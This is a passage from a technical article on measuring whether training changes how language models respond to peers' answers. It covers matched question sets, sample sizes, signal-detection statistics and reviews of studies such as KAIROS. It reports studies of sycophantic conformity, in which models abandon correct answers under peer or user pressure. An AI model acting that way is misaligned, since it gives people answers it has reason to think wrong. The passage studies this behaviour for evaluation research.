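The simplest remedy is to use matched sets, measuring resistance on the questions that both checkpoints answer correctly alone and receptivity on those that both get wrong alone. In the example, the first set contains 500 easy and 100 marginal questions, and both checkpoints have a resistance of 89.2% on it. The second set contains the 200 hard questions, and both checkpoints have a receptivity of 20% on it.

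Matching leaves out the questions that the model learned during training, which may be where peers can most easily mislead it. The evaluator should report resistance on those questions separately, even though there is no earlier figure for comparison. The set that both checkpoints get wrong can also be very small. If they score 60% and 80% without peers, it holds at most 200 of 1,000 questions, and a model is probably least able to recognise a good correction on those.

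Correctness is also a rather coarse criterion for matching, because the old checkpoint may have guessed an answer that the new one can work out every time. Hussain and Nielbo found that guessed answers inflate conformity, so resistance would then rise on the matched set because the model knows more. That is a real improvement, but it is not evidence that the model judges its peers better.

Repeated sampling allows a finer match. The evaluator asks each checkpoint every question several times without peers, for example ten times, and groups the questions by how many answers were right. The evaluator can then compare the old checkpoint's resistance on questions it got right nine or ten times with the new checkpoint's resistance on questions it got right as often. The first answer that the peers contradict should come from a separate run, so that one lucky reply does not affect both the grouping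 and the result.

This requires ten times as many solo answers, and some groups may be nearly empty for one of the checkpoints. The groups may also contain different questions, because the new checkpoint may always answer correctly a question that the old one got right six times. Grouping by the old checkpoint's scores keeps the questions the same, but the model's knowledge of them can still change. Consistency may also mean something different after training, since a method that makes a model's replies more uniform will produce more identical answers, including wrong ones. It is probably worth doing both groupings if the budget allows, and being suspicious of a result that appears in only one.

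To combine the groups into a single number, the evaluator averages their resistance using the same weights for both checkpoints, as Hao and colleagues did when grouping by the number of peers who shared an agent's answer. With weights of 5/6 for easy questions and 1/6 for marginal ones, resistance in the example is 89.2% before and after training. With weights of 5/8 and 3/8, it is 81.9% both times.

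The choice of weights does not affect the conclusion there because neither group changed. Suppose instead that resistance rises from 95% to 97% on easy questions and falls from 60% to 55% on marginal ones. Overall resistance then rises from 89.2% to 90.0% under the first set of weights but falls from 81.9% to 81.3% under the second. No choice of weights is correct in such a case, so the evaluator should report each group's resistance separately. If a single figure is needed, the evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results.

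### A control model trained without peers

The remedies above all adjust the test. Another option is to train a second copy of the model on the same questions, with the same reward and for the same number of steps, but without peer messages. This peer-free training control will usually become more accurate too. If its resistance and receptivity change as much as those of the model trained with peers, then learning from peers did not cause the changes.

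This control shows how much of the difference between two checkpoints would have come from any training on these questions, which the no-peer control in the test does not show.

Training a control model without peers doubles the amount of training, and the control is seldom a perfect match. Peer messages make the prompts longer and sometimes contain the right answer, so the model trained with peers can earn reward in ways the control cannot. The two models may still differ in accuracy when answering alone, in which case the evaluator needs matched sets or fixed weights to compare them. Even if both are trained on the same number of prompts, the control may use more or less computation, depending on the length of its replies.

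### Intervals, sample sizes and training seeds

Both checkpoints should answer the same questions, and the analysis should compare their results question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains why this is more statistically powerful than comparing their averages. A hard question tends to be hard for both checkpoints, so taking the difference within each question removes much of the variation they share.

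One question often supplies several data points, for example when the evaluator repeats it with different peers or scores each of five agents. These data points are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes an estimate look more certain than it is. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing the results of model evaluations, provides clustered standard errors for this reason. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions to address the same problem with paraphrases.

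For switch rates, the evaluator draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, with repeats allowed, and takes all the first and second answers to each one, from both checkpoints and every condition. The evaluator then recalculates resistance, receptivity and their changes, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each measure is its interval. Because the evaluator recounts the correct first answers in each draw, the interval allows for uncertainty in the denominators.

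The number of questions has to be fixed beforehand. For a harmful switch rate of h₁ before training and h₂ after, an unpaired comparison needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] ÷ (h₁ − h₂)²

initially correct answers per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. For 20% against 15%, this is about 900. A checkpoint that is right 60% of the time would need 1,500 questions to supply them. The invented example, with 600 and 800 right answers, would detect its own improvement in resistance only about 68% of the time.

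Pairing can considerably reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose that 11% of the matched questions produce a harmful switch both before and after training, 9% only before, and 4% only after. The rates are still 20% and 15%, but about 400 questions are now enough because the 11% cancel out. The reduction depends on this overlap, which is hard to know without a pilot.

Receptivity is harder to measure than the rate of harmful switches, and it gets harder as the model improves because fewer of its initial answers are wrong. An unpaired test needs about 1,250 initially wrong answers per checkpoint to detect a fall in receptivity from 30% to 25%. A model that is right 80% of the time would have to answer 6,250 questions to produce that many. A sample sized to measure overall accuracy will often be large enough to detect a fall in harmful switches but far too small to detect a fall in corrections.

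To show that training did not make a model stubborn, an evaluator has to rule out a meaningful fall in receptivity. In the invented example, receptivity is 30% before and after training, but with 400 and 200 wrong answers an unpaired 95% interval for the change runs from about −8 to +8 points, so the data are compatible with a fall of seven points. The right tool is an equivalence test, in which the evaluator decides in advance how large a fall would matter and then checks whether the interval excludes it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses such tests, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model. Running the untrained checkpoint through the whole procedure twice would provide the same check here. Any apparent difference in receptivity between the two runs would come from a fault in the procedure or the intervals.

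None of these intervals accounts for the randomness of training. Repeating a training run with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, gives a different checkpoint. Suppose that five runs of one method reduce harmful switches by 8, 6, 5, 1 and −2 points. An evaluator who had only the first run, but tested it on many questions, could report a narrow interval around 8. Treating each run as one observation gives a mean of 3.6 and a 95% interval from −1.4 to 8.6. Enough questions are sufficient for a claim about one checkpoint, but to make a claim about the method, an evaluator needs several seeds for both the method and the control trained without peers.

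### KAIROS: a case with both kinds of training

*Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2026) presents KAIROS, a benchmark that simulates a quiz. A model sees its peers' answers from earlier rounds and their current answers, then gives its own. The team used KAIROS to compare several kinds of training, including one with peers and one without, which makes it a useful case for the methods above.

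The program first samples the model's answers without peers to estimate its beliefs, then uses them to script three to six peers. In four earlier rounds, the peers agree with the model anywhere from never to always, and the team calls this level of agreement rapport. In the current round, the peers either support the model's answer or oppose it in an "easy" or "hard" form. The test has 3,000 multiple-choice questions from nine datasets on reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creativity.

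The team trained five small models on 10,000 examples from other datasets. For supervised fine-tuning, they paired the quiz context with the correct reply. For GRPO, they varied whether the prompt included peers, whether it asked the model to stage an internal debate between several voices, and whether the reward depended only on the final answer or also on the form of that debate. They also tried filtering the training data. They got the best results by including peers, using a plain prompt and rewarding only the final answer.

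The team's 2025 results include the models' accuracy on each dataset when answering alone and with peers. The table shows the average percentages over the nine datasets for the untrained models and for those trained using GRPO with a plain prompt and a correctness reward.

| Model | Untrained: alone | Untrained: with peers | Trained without peers: alone | Trained without peers: with peers | Trained with peers: alone | Trained with peers: with peers |
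|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.9 | 48.8 | 62.7 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5 | 52.3 | 72.7 | 57.7 | 70.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.0 | 58.4 | 77.5 | 65.5 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.9 | 43.8 | 58.2 | 50.2 | 55.7 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.5 | 52.5 | 63.8 | 56.1 | 63.8 | 57.3 |

The model's accuracy when answering alone rose by 7 to 15 points, so raw counts and relative changes are misleading here. Some of this gain may not be new knowledge. On a set of competition maths problems, a prompt meant to boost the confidence of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B raised its solo accuracy from 31.2% to 67.0%, nearly as high as GRPO with peers did (71.2%). The standard test prompt asks only for an answer, so GRPO may have partly taught the model to work through a problem before answering.

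#### Why the claims about robustness differ

According to the summary in declare-lab's *KAIROS* code repository, the best GRPO setup achieved the highest performance but left models less robust to social influence than the untrained ones. In the abstract of the 2026 conference paper, Song and colleagues instead claim that carefully configured GRPO improves both robustness and overall performance in smaller models. The 2026 wording is current, so anyone citing the project should use it.

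KAIROS measures robustness as the relative change in accuracy when a model answers with peers instead of alone. In the 2025 results, this change averaged −7.70% for untrained models, −7.26% for GRPO and −15.82% for supervised fine-tuning. The difference between untrained models and GRPO is so small that its direction can depend on the choice of models or GRPO setups. When training included peers, the change went from +1.8% to −6.1% for Qwen2.5-3B, which looks like a loss of robustness, and from −10.6% to −6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, which looks like a gain.

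The 2025 tables are also inconsistent, which makes the comparison even less reliable. For the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, the summary by category gives 53.5% accuracy on reasoning questions when the model answers alone, but the three reasoning datasets average only 40.0%. The relative change is −27.7% based on the summary and about −4.5% based on the datasets. The trained model's change was −19.5%, so training improved robustness if the summary figures are used but reduced it if the dataset figures are used.

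The accuracy identity indicates that training probably did not make Qwen2.5-3B easier to mislead. If its receptivity, averaged over all kinds of peers, was 30% before training, then its scores of 47.9% alone and 48.8% with peers imply that it kept 69% of its right answers. After training, it scored 61.7% alone. With the same rates as before, it would have scored about 54% with peers, a relative change of −12%, but it scored 57.9%. Its responses to peers seem to have improved even though its robustness score went down, much as in the invented example. The 30% is a guess, but the conclusion also holds at 20% and 40%, where the predicted scores are 57% and 51%.

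#### Training with and without peers

Models trained without peers serve as a control, which most studies lack. All five models were at least as accurate alone after training without peers as after training with them, but less accurate in the quiz, where they saw peers' answers. The comparison is cleanest for Qwen2.5-14B. The version trained without peers scored 77.5% alone and 65.5% in the quiz, while the version trained with peers scored 76.4% and 71.5%. Better first answers cannot explain the second version's six-point advantage in the quiz, because it was slightly less accurate alone.

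The identity leads to a similar conclusion. Assuming the untrained Qwen2.5-14B had a receptivity between 20% and 40%, both trained versions would have scored between 62% and 67% with peers if training had left the rates unchanged. The version trained without peers scored in that range, so its larger relative drop (15.6%, up from 8.7% before training) need not mean that it became more suggestible. The version trained with peers scored well above the range. This calculation ignores the changing mix of questions, which would probably have lowered both scores if nothing else had changed.

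For each of the two Llama models, the advantage of training with peers was only about one point. On 3,000 questions, an unpaired interval for such a difference is about ±2.5 points, so these results are compatible with no effect. The tables give one result per setup and don't show the spread across training seeds. The plain setup with peers was also the best of eight GRPO setups, and picking the best one after seeing the scores tends to overstate its performance. *evalci* corrects for this kind of selection by adjusting for every pairwise comparison, not only those an author chooses to report.

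Including peers in training does not by itself reduce the drop in accuracy when peers are present. After supervised fine-tuning, which also used the quiz context, Qwen2.5-14B scored 65.3% alone and 48.8% with peers, a much larger drop than before training.

#### Results by direction

Accuracy alone cannot show whether the extra six points came from resistance or receptivity. A model that scores 76.4% alone would score about 71.5% with peers whether it kept 84% of its right answers and corrected 30% of its wrong ones, or kept 75% and corrected 60%. The team reports changes in both directions for the untrained, fine-tuned and GRPO models, using "utility" for the share of wrong answers that become right.

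On average, supervised fine-tuning lowered resistance by 16.3 points and raised utility by 6.6. This is the opposite of stubbornness, and the details suggest that the models had learned to go along with their peers. When peers supported its right answers, Qwen2.5-7B kept 81% of them before training and 100% afterwards. Under easy opposition, Llama-3.2-3B corrected 44.1% of its wrong answers before training and 94.5% afterwards. Under hard opposition, fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than untrained ones.

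GRPO left resistance within one point of its original level and kept the gain in utility, which at face value is evidence against stubbornness. Under hard opposition, resistance in Qwen2.5-14B rose from 54.0% to 57.7% and utility from 13.9% to 16.7%, but neither change is convincing. Even if a third of all the questions were in this condition, the interval for the 3.7-point rise in resistance would be about ±5 points.

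#### Whether the rates allow a before-and-after reading

Both rates mix cases that should be separated. The utility formula divides by all initially wrong answers, including those where no peer had the right one. Facing peers who had always agreed with it, the untrained Qwen2.5-14B corrected 72.5% of its mistakes under easy opposition, 13.9% under hard opposition, where the peers apparently seldom offered the right answer, and 2.9% when the peers supported the mistake. An equal mix of the three conditions would give a utility of about 30%, which would make a model that usually accepts a good correction look rather unreceptive.

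Resistance has the opposite problem, because it includes right answers that the peers supported. Under the same rapport, Qwen2.5-14B kept 99.2% of its right answers when peers supported them, 54.0% under hard opposition, and 51.2% under easy opposition. An average over the three is far higher than the model's resistance to wrong peers. Training could also raise this average by making the model steadier when its peers agree with it, even if it became no better at resisting pressure.

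The peers and the history of earlier rounds also change between checkpoints, because the program scripts the peers from the beliefs of the model being tested. A model that has become more certain after training may be shown less plausible alternatives, so a rise in resistance could come from the model, from weaker opposition, or from both. The KAIROS results can therefore be used to compare how well each model performs on a quiz built around it, but not to estimate precisely how much training changed its response to the same peers.

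The evaluation script published by declare-lab takes the location of the test data as a setting, so an evaluator can run a better test by generating the peers' answers once, from the untrained checkpoint, and giving the same file to every trained version. Some labels for support and opposition will then be wrong, because peers who supported the untrained model's wrong answer oppose a trained model that has learned the right one. The evaluator therefore has to re-sort the cases by each checkpoint's own first answer, then calculate resistance only where the peers are wrong and receptivity only where at least one is right. Comparing the versions trained with and without peers in this way, on questions that both answer correctly or both answer incorrectly without peers, would show which kind of switch accounts for the six-point difference in Qwen2.5-14B.

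## Separating better judgement from reluctance to change

Plotting each checkpoint's resistance against its receptivity helps to show whether training has improved the model's judgement or only made it more reluctant to change. Each checkpoint is a point, with receptivity on the horizontal axis and resistance on the vertical axis. An arrow from the old checkpoint to the new one shows how both measures changed over training.

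A model in the top right corner keeps every right answer and accepts every correction. A model that never changes its answer is in the top left corner, and one that always adopts its peers' answer is in the bottom right. On the straight line between those two corners, a model switches equally often whether its peers are right or wrong.

An arrow pointing up and to the right means better judgement, because the model has become both harder to mislead and easier to correct. An arrow up and to the left means stubbornness, because the model has become harder to mislead but also harder to correct. An arrow down and to the right means the model has become more compliant, as the fine-tuned models in KAIROS did. An arrow down and to the left means it has become easier to mislead and harder to correct.

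An arrow is hard to judge when it shows a large gain in resistance and a small loss of receptivity, or the reverse. Judging it requires deciding how much loss in one is acceptable for a given gain in the other.

### J, d′ and c

The simplest summary treats a point of each as equal:

J = resistance + receptivity − 1.

If every reply is readable, J also equals receptivity minus the harmful switch rate, so it directly measures selectivity. It is 1 in the top right corner and 0 anywhere on the line between the two corners where unselective models fall. Suppose the peers of Models A and B always contradicted the first answer. Before training, resistance was 83.3% and receptivity was 20%, so J was 0.03. Training raised J to 0.20 for Model A and lowered it to 0.02 for Model B.

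By the accuracy identity, the net effect of such a discussion is J/2 when exactly half of the first answers are right. At any other starting accuracy, the two rates carry different weights, so J does not measure how useful the discussion is.

J also mixes up two things. A model that becomes extremely reluctant ends up near the top left corner, where J is close to 0, even if it is as good as ever at telling right peers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence for responding, and that the observer responds when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use it to study when language models decide to act. Applied to peers, the response is a switch, a beneficial switch is a hit, and a harmful switch is a false alarm. The formulas become

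d′ = z(receptivity) + z(resistance)

c = ½ × [z(resistance) − z(receptivity)].

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The statistic d′ measures selectivity as the distance between the evidence for right peers and the evidence for wrong ones, in units of their spread. The statistic c measures reluctance as the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two. A positive c means the model leans towards keeping its answer.

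For Model B, d′ barely changes (0.13 to 0.10) while c rises from 0.90 to 1.33, so the change is almost entirely added reluctance. Model A's d′ can't be calculated directly because its resistance is 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, handles such cases by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. With this correction, Model A's d′ is about 2.3. The same perfect record on a test a tenth of the size would give only 1.6, so d′ is unreliable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

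Model A's c also rises, to 2.0, although the model accepts as many corrections as before. The formula counts every switch the model no longer makes as reluctance, including harmful switches. A higher c is therefore a sign of stubbornness only if receptivity has fallen.

The wording of the second request can affect c too. Dong and colleagues asked some questions in reverse, so that "No" meant acting, and found that most of four models' apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "No". An evaluator who asks "Do you want to change your answer?" could measure the same preference, so asking for the answer itself is safer.

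### The two rates come from different questions

In an ordinary signal-detection experiment, the trials differ only in the signal. Here, the two rates come from questions of different difficulty, and a model is usually surer of its right answers. A model that switched whenever it was unsure, regardless of the merits of its peers' answers, would therefore still get a positive d′. A model might also reject a correction because the question is too hard for it, which lowers d′ for a reason unrelated to its peers. A single value of J or d′ is therefore not very informative, and the change between two checkpoints on matched questions is more useful.

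An extra condition solves the problem for part of the test. On the questions that the model first got wrong, the evaluator shows it wrong peers as well as correct ones. The question and the first answer stay the same, and only the correctness of the peers' answer varies. Qu and colleagues ran this condition, and their models adopted the peers' answer on 56.8% of such questions when the peers agreed on a wrong option and on 51.5% when they agreed on the right one (54.0% if one peer had an impressive title). On questions that they could not answer themselves, these models were apparently no more likely to adopt a correct answer than a wrong one.

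Another approach is to use questions that the model at first sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, did this with arithmetic problems and pushback from a user rather than from peers. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Sonnet often redid the calculation, while Haiku mostly changed its answer without showing any working.

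A model that wavers between answers tends to drift back to its more usual one, whatever anyone tells it. Huang and Zhang therefore averaged over problems the model mostly gets right and problems it mostly gets wrong, which should cancel out this drift. This makes the comparison cleaner, but only for questions near the limit of the model's knowledge.

### Six methods and one line

Hussain and Nielbo have made the most thorough use of the two rates so far, in a study of the downsides of making a model resist its peers. They tested 23 models with between 14 and 70 billion parameters on questions from MMLU, SimpleQA and GPQA-Main, a larger version of GPQA-Diamond. After a model had answered alone, it saw four scripted assistants all give the same answer, which was wrong if the model had been right and right if the model had been wrong.

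The second prompt did not include the model's first answer, so the test measures how far peers shift a new answer away from the one the model gives alone, rather than how strongly the model sticks to an answer it has already stated.

On MMLU, one wrong peer changed 11.2% of right answers to the peer's answer, and four wrong peers changed 22.8%. The rate rose to 24.9% when the four peers added a one-line reason and fell to 18.6% when they claimed absolute certainty. With three wrong peers and one correct dissenter, the rate was 15.3%.

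Hussain and Nielbo then tried six ways to reduce conformity:

- Devil's Advocate replaces one of the four peers with a dissenter who gives a different answer, which is also wrong.
- Question Distillation tells the model to focus on the question and ignore how the others framed their answers.
- Empowered Persona tells it that it is a confident, independent expert.
- Reflection asks it to "reconsider the question carefully on its own merits".
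- Anchored Reconsideration, which they wrote themselves, lets the model change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason.
- Reasoning first, also their own, asks the model to work through the question step by step before answering.

Under the first five, the model had to answer immediately, giving a single letter on the multiple-choice sets. The table shows the average rates on MMLU, from which J, d′ and c can be calculated.

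| Condition | Resistance | Receptivity | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.9% | 59.6% | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Devil's Advocate | 76.4% | 55.9% | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Question Distillation | 80.0% | 53.8% | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Empowered Persona | 79.4% | 50.1% | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | 79.8% | 48.9% | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Reflection | 82.8% | 44.3% | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
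| Reasoning first | 77.5% | 61.8% | 0.39 | 1.06 | 0.23 |

All five quick methods increased resistance and reduced receptivity. Reflection increased resistance the most, by 7.9 points, and reduced receptivity by 15.3 points. On the plot, the five methods and the untreated baseline fall close to a straight line, which Hussain and Nielbo call a frontier. The line accounts for 88% of the variation (R²) in average resistance on MMLU, 80% on GPQA and 90% on SimpleQA.

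The slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two sets. This is stronger evidence than the line through six points, which could fit well by chance.

Along the MMLU line, receptivity falls by about two points for each point that resistance rises. In signal-detection terms, this is mostly a change in reluctance (c). If Reflection had raised c to 0.54 and left d′ unchanged, resistance would have been about 84% and receptivity about 46%, close to the actual results. The small fall in d′, from 0.91 to 0.80, may not be real, because it was calculated from rates averaged over models whose conformity ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%. The d′ of averaged rates is not the average of the models' own d′.

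An independent result looks similar. Qu and colleagues' reflection prompt moved d′ only from −0.29 to −0.21, while it moved c from −0.21 to 0.33. Similarly, Hao and colleagues' instruction to GPT-4o suppressed both kinds of switch.

Stubbornness can still raise accuracy. If the peers always contradict the first answer, Reflection raises accuracy after discussion for any model that answers correctly on its own more than about 66% of the time. A model that starts at 75% accuracy would gain about two percentage points, although it has become no more selective about when to change its answer.

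#### When J and d′ disagree

On SimpleQA, Reflection raised resistance from 17.8% to 27.8% and lowered receptivity from 94.3% to 86.3%. J rose slightly, from 0.12 to 0.14, but d′ fell from 0.66 to 0.51 because it gives more weight than J does to changes near 100%. The right summary depends on how the model's resistance and receptivity trade off when only its reluctance to change varies, which can't be determined from either formula.

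To check whether training did more than a one-sentence instruction could, the evaluator can test the untrained checkpoint with several such instructions and plot its resistance against its receptivity to get a line. The natural measure is then Hussain and Nielbo's "frontier gap", which is the resistance a method reaches minus the resistance the line predicts at the same receptivity. If a trained checkpoint lands on the line, a one-sentence instruction would have had the same effect as the training.

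#### Where reasoning helped

Reasoning first had a gap of 3.3 points on MMLU. It gained 2.6 points of resistance and 2.2 of receptivity, but these gains are too small to be statistically clear on their own. Hussain and Nielbo then split MMLU's 57 subjects into 20 where answers can be derived, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that depend mostly on recall.

| MMLU subjects | Condition | Resistance | Receptivity | d′ | c |
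|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable | No intervention | 70.7% | 62.9% | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Derivable | Reasoning first | 77.9% | 72.5% | 1.37 | 0.09 |
| Recall | No intervention | 76.3% | 57.9% | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Recall | Reasoning first | 77.1% | 56.7% | 0.91 | 0.29 |

On derivable subjects, resistance rose by 7.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 12.4) and receptivity by 9.6 (0.4 to 19.2). A training method should aim for this pattern, a large rise in d′ with almost no change in c. On recall subjects, neither measure changed much. On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning raised resistance and lowered receptivity, as the other methods did. Hussain and Nielbo explain that a derivation gives the model evidence independent of its peers, but only if the model can complete it correctly, which these models seldom could on GPQA.

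The researchers divided the subjects into two groups after seeing the pattern across datasets, which makes the division weaker evidence. However, a rater who knew nothing about the study put 56 of the 57 subjects in the same groups as they did, and the difference between the groups appeared in both halves of a split sample.

A larger problem is that the study had no condition in which models reasoned without peers. The first answers were quick, and a model that works through a maths problem will correct some of its quick mistakes on its own. This probably accounts for some of the 9.6 points, but only a no-peer control with the same instruction to reason could show how many.

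Qu and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning cut the harmful switch rate from 63.9% to 36.5% but made models less likely to accept corrections, even though four of the seven datasets were puzzles that can be solved by reasoning. Their models were smaller and were shown their first-round reasoning when they answered again, and Qu and colleagues suspect that a model follows its earlier reasoning even when that reasoning is wrong. Huang and Zhang found some evidence for this when they gave Sonnet 4.6 a wrong answer with a faulty derivation. It gave way to a user's challenge far less often than when they gave it the wrong answer alone. So it probably matters whether the model reasons afresh after seeing its peers' answers or rereads an argument for its first answer.

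#### Guessed answers and other limits

If a model either knows the answer or picks one of four options at random, guesses make up about 12% of its right answers at the average MMLU accuracy and up to 57% on GPQA. To separate guesses from known answers, Hussain and Nielbo looked at the right answers that models kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. Four wrong peers overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, compared with 73.4% and 84.0% of the other right answers.

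This shows that guessing does not fully explain conformity, but the split is partly circular. A model that changes an answer when one peer disagrees will usually change it when four do, whether it guessed the answer or is easily swayed.

The split also suggests how much knowledge alone could change a trained checkpoint's conformity. The MMLU figures imply that about 14% of right answers were fragile. If training halved that share and changed nothing else, conformity would fall from 22.8% to about 19%.

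Across the 23 models, those with higher accuracy had higher resistance (a correlation of 0.67 on MMLU) and lower receptivity (−0.42), whereas conformity had no relation to size. A model that only learns more may therefore become more resistant and less receptive, just as a model that becomes stubborn would. These correlations compare different models and don't show the effect of training, but they are a good reason to insist on matched questions.

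Question difficulty matters even more. Without any intervention, c was 0.21 on MMLU, −0.37 on GPQA and −1.25 on SimpleQA. The same models looked cautious on one benchmark and extremely compliant on another, so values of c from different benchmarks are not comparable.

Hussain and Nielbo acknowledge several other limits. They used one prompt wording per condition, a single exchange instead of a debate, and no randomness in the models' replies. A language model graded the SimpleQA answers, and nobody checked its grades against human ones. They also had no placebo, such as peer messages without content. They argue that social influence explains the switches because 83.6% of the abandoned MMLU answers moved to the option that the peers had named. But the speakerless assertions that Hu and Qu tested would also pull a model to the named option, so this figure doesn't establish that the influence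 was social. The effect of those assertions remained when Hu and Qu paraphrased them or hid the answer options.

### Hu's argument that filtering needs self-knowledge

*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) gives a reason why it is hard for a model to resist only the peers who are wrong. Switching away from the first answer is harmful exactly when that answer was right. A filter that blocks only harmful switches would therefore have to detect whether the first answer was right, so it can do no better than the model's ability to judge its own correctness.

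The argument is sound for harmful switches but weaker for beneficial ones, because Hu labels every switch away from a wrong answer as beneficial. Some of those switches are lateral, from one wrong answer to another, and a filter based only on whether the first answer was wrong would allow them.

How tight the limit is depends on how well signals from a model separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Hu measured this using AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The signals included the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, and its internal activations. Across six model families, the best signal scored between 0.64 (Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions) and 0.89 (Qwen2.5-7B on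 ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions). Among Qwen models, scores did not improve beyond 7 billion parameters.

Hu then tested how well the same kinds of signal separate harmful switches from other switches. In seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, the signals did this no better than they recognised right answers. The exception had only 35 switches. A classifier given the model's written justification for switching scored 0.46, no better than chance. The wording of a reply is therefore a risky basis for judging whether a model switched for a good reason.

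The normal model behind d′ gives d′ = √2 × z(AUROC), so Hu's AUROC range of 0.64 to 0.89 corresponds to a d′ between about 0.5 and 1.7. In a test where peers always contradict the first answer and give no reasons, a model relying on self-knowledge could be roughly this selective. The average d′ of 0.91 in Hussain and Nielbo's baseline falls inside this range, although the models and questions differ. Hu's figures come from the best signals tried, so they are lower bounds that a better signal could raise.

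#### The steering result

Hu also tried to make models more selective about switching answers by steering them, which means adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations while it runs. Hu used the direction that best distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones. If the model could use this information, harmful switches should become less frequent while beneficial ones continue at the same rate. At moderate steering strengths, the two rates changed by almost the same amount, and an equivalence test put the difference below five points. Hu concludes that steering changes how often a model switches but not which switches it makes.

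The detailed results only partly support this. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, neither the harmful nor the beneficial rate moved by more than 1.3 points in the range where the test found equivalence, so steering had hardly any effect to compare. For Qwen2.5-3B at the strongest setting, the harmful rate fell by 63 points from 96%, and the beneficial rate fell by 30 points from 98%. Hu does not count this as a usable filter because it loses so many corrections. But if these rates are read as a harmful switch rate and receptivity, J rose from 0.02 to 0.35 and d′ from about 0.3 to 0.9. This does not prove that steering works, because the effect appeared in one model and d′ is imprecise when rates start so close to 100%, but it does suggest that "no selective effect" is too strong a summary.

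#### What the argument leaves open

In Hu's study, the model saw only how many peers chose each option, sometimes with their average confidence, and the peers supplied no evidence. If a peer points out an arithmetic slip, the model can recognise that its first answer was wrong even if it had no doubts before. The equivalence still holds, but the limit is higher because the model now knows more about whether it is correct. Hu accepts this and recommends adding information before the switch, for example from a search tool or an independent check.

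Training could also raise the limit directly by improving the model's ability to tell when it is right, which a correctness reward encourages. If d′ rises in a test where peers give only their answers, the model has likely become better at estimating its own accuracy or gained knowledge of the subject. Getting better at assessing arguments might not raise d′ unless peers also give arguments for their answers.

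### From prompts to training

Hussain and Nielbo measured how prompts, not training, move a model along their line. An instruction can make a model favour its own answer or its peers', but it adds no knowledge. Training changes the weights, so it could move a model above, along or below the line. Persuasion-balanced training, which rewards both resisting wrong arguments and accepting right ones, is an attempt to move it above.

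Studies of other tasks show that training can change either quantity. Dong and colleagues asked models whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. They steered four models towards acting, then trained an unsteered copy of each to imitate the steered version. The copies became readier to act, but their ability to tell good actions from bad did not change significantly. Training on correct answers instead improved that ability in all four models and raised accuracy on unseen questions by 17 to 24 points.

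The greater readiness to act carried over to six other benchmarks, but the better discrimination did not. If training on peers generalizes the same way, a model could become selective about changing its answers on questions like those it trained on, and merely reluctant to change them on all others.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with versions given the usual assistant training after pretraining. That training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 for judging whether a person or an AI had written a text, but it improved judgements of whether negated statements were true. Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one training set. The model then judged newspaper and textbook passages better, but its judgements of chat messages fell below chance. Reluctance cannot produce a result below chance, because a threshold affects human and AI text alike.

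### Reading the pattern of change

The table below gives a verdict for each pattern, assuming matched questions, frozen peer messages and a correction for changes that happen without peers. "Same" means that an equivalence test has ruled out a meaningful change. When the two rates move in opposite directions, the verdict depends on d′ or, better, on whether the trained checkpoint lies above the line produced by varying the untrained checkpoint's prompt.

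| Resistance | Receptivity | Selectivity (d′ or gap above the line) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Higher | Better judgement |
| Higher | Same | Higher | Better judgement: fewer harmful switches at no cost, as in Model A |
| Same | Higher | Higher | Better judgement: more corrections at no cost |
| Higher | Lower | Same or lower | Stubbornness, as in Model B |
| Higher | Lower | Higher | More selective but also more reluctant: report both |
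| Lower | Higher | Same or lower | More compliant |
| Lower | Higher | Higher | More selective and less reluctant: report the extra harmful switches |
| Lower | Same | Lower | Easier to mislead |
| Same | Lower | Lower | Harder to correct, with nothing gained |
| Lower | Lower | Lower | Worse judgement |
| Same | Same | Same | No meaningful change in the response to peers |
| Higher | Too uncertain to tell | Too uncertain to tell | Undecided: test more questions that the model first gets wrong |

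## A worked comparison: training to resist against training in both directions

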